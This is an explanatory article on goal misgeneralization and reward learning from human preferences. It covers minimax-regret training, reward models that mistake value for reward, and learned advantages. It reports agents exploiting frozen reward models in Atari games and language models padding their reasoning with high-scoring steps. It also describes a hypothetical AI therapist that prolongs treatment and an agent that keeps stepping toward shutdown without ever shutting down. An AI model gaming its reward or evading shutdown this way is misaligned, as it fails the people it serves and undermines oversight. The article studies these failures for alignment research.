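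The full model also lets the agent learn some features faster than others and confuse similar ones. With 57 fitted parameters, it described 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

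The old preference survives in this example for the same reason that the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. If red crosses never appear in the second stage, preferring them doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so training doesn't remove the preference. The study can't show whether the critic or bootstrapping also helps preserve old goals. All the agents used PPO, with one random seed each, and Brown and Young left methods such as DQN for future work.

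### Finding the levels that separate goals

If ambiguous data are the cause, more experience of situations where the goals call for different behavior should help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this experience is needed and how to find such situations automatically.

In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels where going to the corner is a poor way to get the cheese. A policy that always goes to the corner can be optimal on all the other levels, in which case its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, this gap is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore produce this policy, even if it would fail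 on nearly every level after deployment.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead minimizes regret on the worst mix that an adversary could choose. The proof that this works is short:

1. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can do the best thing in every level and have zero regret everywhere.
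2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.
3. The levels in deployment are one such mix, so the policy's average return there is within ε of the best possible.

A policy that always goes to the corner can't pass this test, because the adversary would choose levels with the cheese somewhere else. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

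Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with approximations of this method on three tasks, using PPO throughout. Ordinarily trained agents misgeneralized on two tasks until about 10% of levels separated the goals, and on the third until about 1% did. They got high returns on the substitute goal, so they were not simply incompetent. The approximate methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. In the cheese task, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. When given the exact best return for each level, it generalized well on all three tasks even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

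The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the practical version of the method uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved there, which can be too low. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one because it spends its time collecting keys. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2. The method then passes over the level, though the agent has a lot to learn from it, and the low estimate goes uncorrected. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

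Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could estimate the best return with a separate policy or with the predictions of a value network. Using a value network would make the remedy depend on a critic's accuracy in unfamiliar levels, and the critic in CoinRun was inaccurate in such levels. Their approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that separate the goals. If it is wrong there, the adversary will select those levels and train the agent on the faulty reward.

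## When value is mistaken for reward

Value estimates can also get into the reward. Designers who cannot write down a reward often learn one from people's choices, which can reflect what someone expects to happen later as well as what they like. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

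A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something they want because it leads to something else. A state that serves only an instrumental goal can have high value but no reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value if it mixes the two kinds of goal.

### What people judge in a short clip

The usual way to learn a reward from choices comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model r̂ using the formula

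P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( Σ r̂ over clip 1 − Σ r̂ over clip 2 )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The sum of the rewards within a clip is its *partial return*. The formula ignores whatever might happen after the clip ends.

People don't seem to judge clips by partial return. In chess, where only the result counts, capturing a queen earns no reward, but most players would prefer a clip that shows it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two clips from a task that deducts 1 point per step. Both clips last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. In one, the agent takes the best route to its goal, and in the other it makes moves that will lose it 4 points overall. Partial return predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but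 most would probably choose the better route. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that a model based on such losses fitted a set of real human choices better than partial return did. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids using partial return to simulate human choices.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people add up the rewards in a clip and then add the value they expect from its last state:

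score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s₍T−1₎) + V(s_T)

This is an undiscounted n-step return, with a person's expectations in place of a critic's estimate. *SP3O* (2026) uses a similar model, but assumes that people predict how well the policy they are watching will do, since they may not know the best policy.

### How a reward model learns values

If people choose in this way and the designer fits the standard formula, the reward model can learn the value function instead of the reward. Marklund and colleagues proved this for clips that show a single step:

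1. Both clips start in the same state s₀. One ends in state x and the other in state y.
2. The person compares r(s₀) + V(x) with r(s₀) + V(y). The reward at s₀ cancels, so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y).
3. The reward model compares r̂(s₀) + r̂(x) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(y), so its prediction depends only on r̂(x) − r̂(y).
4. With unlimited data, the best fit makes these two differences equal for every pair of end states in the data.
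5. If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant.

The proof also assumes that choices follow the logistic formula exactly and that the model can give each state any reward. The constant doesn't matter because Marklund and colleagues consider tasks that never end and judge policies by average reward per step.

With longer clips, the rewards inside them also affect the choice, and the model learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues analyze mixtures of the form

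r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

where β, the *degree of conflation*, is between 0 and 1. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

### A prize that is slow to reach again

Their main example has three states and two actions:

| State | True reward | Next state if the agent moves | Next state if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Middle with probability ε, otherwise common | Common |
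| Middle | −1 | Terminal | Middle |
| Terminal | M | Common | Common |

The terminal state is the terminal goal and the middle state is the instrumental goal. Suppose the prize M is 20 and ε is 1/30. An agent that always moves takes 32 steps on average to complete a cycle, 30 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.59 per step, which is the highest possible average. The lowest is −1 per step, which an agent earns by staying in the middle state.

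Suppose a reward model assigns a reward of 1 to the middle state and the correct reward to the other two. Under these rewards, staying in the middle state earns 1 per step, while always moving earns 21/32, or about 0.66. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will go to the middle state and stay there.

The table compares this reward with others. In a task like this one, a state's value is the total reward that follows it, minus the long-run average reward for each step. If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal state's value is 20 − 0.59 = 19.4, and the middle state's is 19.4 − 1 − 0.59 = 17.8.

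| What the agent receives as reward | Common | Middle | Terminal | Average per step, staying in the middle | Average per step, always moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | −1 | 0.59 |
| True reward except in the middle | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0 | 0.88 | 19.94 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Value | 0 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 1.16 |

With these settings, any degree of conflation above about 0.087 makes the agent stay in the middle state. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst possible true reward. Their proof requires M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, which is stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1, the proof requires a prize of more than 900, but 20 is enough in the table.

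If the reward model has learned the value function itself, the result depends much less on the settings. At ε = 1/30, any prize above 1.04 makes the agent stay in the middle state.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make slight conflation dangerous. The agent cannot often visit states with high reward, but it can often visit states with a high value and a reward well below average. If ε were 1/3, a cycle would take only five steps, so the agent could reach the prize often. Always moving would then earn 4.2 per step when the middle state has a learned reward of 1, and the agent would go on to the prize. It would also go on if it could not stay in the middle state.

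### Counting the future twice

The numbers 0, 17.8 and 19.4 are correct as values, and an agent that used them as values would behave well. In the middle state, it would move, because moving leads to a state worth 19.4 and staying leads to one worth 17.8.

Using these values as rewards counts the future twice. The middle state's value of 17.8 already includes the prize the agent could go on to win. An agent that adds up its rewards collects this 17.8 again at every step it stays, without ever winning the prize. An agent that considered only the next state's value would still move, but with a discount factor of just 0.1, staying looks better.

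Rewarding the change in value avoids the double counting. Entering the middle state then earns 17.8, going on to the prize earns 1.6, and returning to the common state loses 19.4. A full cycle adds up to zero, and staying in the middle state earns nothing. Adding these changes to the true reward is called potential-based shaping, and it doesn't change the best policy.

Designers who reward a language model for individual steps of reasoning face the same choice. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem, and each step earns a reward equal to that chance. Ten steps that accomplish nothing then earn 9, while a correct answer might earn only 1. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that step rewards should measure progress, using advantages instead of values. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards the change in average accuracy from one step to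 the next. Most steps change the accuracy very little, so it also gives them discounted credit for changes that soon follow.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in *Stop Summation* when they used a model's scores for the correctness of each step as rewards. Language models trained to maximize the sum of these scores learned to write high-scoring introductory thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed early. Using the lowest future score instead of the sum avoided this. The parallel is only partial because the scores rated the steps rather than predicting success.

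### Using advantages as rewards

Knox and colleagues studied a less harmful version of the mistake. They assumed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much less return its actions yield than the best ones would. Fitting the standard formula to such choices estimates each action's advantage under the best policy, Q(s, a) − V(s).

Exact advantages work well as rewards. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. No policy can therefore collect more than 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action collects exactly 0. In the three-state example, moving earns 0, while staying in the middle state earns −1.59 per step.

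Learned advantages are riskier to use as reward. If the two clips in each pair have the same length, adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data cannot determine that constant. In a task that can end, the constant affects what the agent does. Suppose there is no discounting. If every learned advantage is 0.1 too high, an agent that keeps taking the best action without finishing collects 0.1 per step forever. If every learned advantage is 0.1 too low, reaching a good ending 20 steps away gives a total reward of −2. A bad ending one step away, with a true advantage of −1, gives −1.1, so the agent chooses it.

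Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices. They predicted that an agent would avoid ending the episode if any loop had a positive total, and would seek an ending if every loop had a negative total. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. Adding clips that continued past the end of an episode with no further reward moved the highest advantages closer to 0, but didn't remove the bias completely.

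The mistake also has a benefit. In these grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, because the advantages gave it immediate feedback on how good each action was. This faster learning, along with the fact that performance differed in only a small number of runs, helps explain why the standard formula has worked well in practice even though it poorly describes how people choose.

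Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Developers trained these models to maximize the score of each response and ignored later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. The score then only has to rank responses to the same prompt, and a correct advantage or value does this as well as a reward. The difference between these quantities would matter if developers added up the scores over a long conversation.

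### Evidence from Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using rewards learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In one experiment, they froze a reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward from the frozen model rose while the game score fell sharply.

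Marklund and colleagues see conflation in two of these cases. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They note that in a video of the run, the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder. The top rung resembles the middle state because it is easy to stay there and it leads to a prize that the agent cannot keep collecting. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, and Marklund and colleagues treat the apparent reward for near misses as a separate problem.

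However, these cases don't clearly show that human foresight got into the reward. The frozen models seem to come from runs in which a program compared clips by their game scores, without looking ahead. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecise timing. A model that learns from whole clips can credit the moments just before a reward, which looks like mistaking value for reward but has a different cause.

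The runs with human labels are better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told the labelers to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, but their labels still reflected their ideas about how to play. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, which trapped agents in repetitive behavior. In Beamrider, human labels worked better than simulated ones, probably because they gave the agent useful guidance.

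Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. If labeling continues during training, labelers see the exploit and can mark it as bad. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) likewise recommends that agents keep learning about the reward as they act, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences.

### Possible cases outside games

Marklund and colleagues also describe an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increases the time. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward these short successes. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the AI could earn more by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. Similarly, if a person wants an agent to shut down and the reward model rewards steps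 toward that, the agent might keep taking those steps without ever shutting down.

Both cases are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues did not measure conflation in any deployed system. Their theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition too strict for real reward models, since it requires the same mixture of reward and value in every state, but people's foresight would probably influence some states much more than others. A strongly pessimistic offline agent might avoid the problem if nobody in its data lingered at the intermediate step.

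### When people expect the wrong future

The proof for single-step clips holds even if the person's expectations are wrong. The reward model learns whatever values the person has in mind, including mistaken ones.

Suppose, in the three-state example, that moving from the middle state leads back to the common state, but the person believes it leads to the prize. An agent with the true reward would discover that the middle state carries a penalty of 1 and doesn't lead to the prize, so it would stay in the common state. An agent trained with the person's values as its reward receives 17.8 in the middle state and stays there. The person's value bias has become a misspecified reward. Experience can correct an agent's own overestimates but not this error, because the agent receives the high reward on every visit. The error remains even if the agent's critic is perfectly accurate about the learned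 reward.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the person's values as two separate functions. A state in the middle of a clip contributes only its reward to the score, while the last state contributes its value, so sufficiently varied clips can distinguish reward from value. Single-step clips that start in the same state can't be used for this, because the reward cancels when they are compared.

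They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The method recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same state, because the values then canceled. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

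The method fails if people judge clips by regret and have wrong beliefs about the environment. Suppose a robot is at the left edge of a grid, the treasure is on the right, and the person wrongly believes that moving left will make the robot reappear on the right. The person will judge moving left to be the best action. The method then learns this judgment as part of the reward, and the robot keeps moving into the wall.
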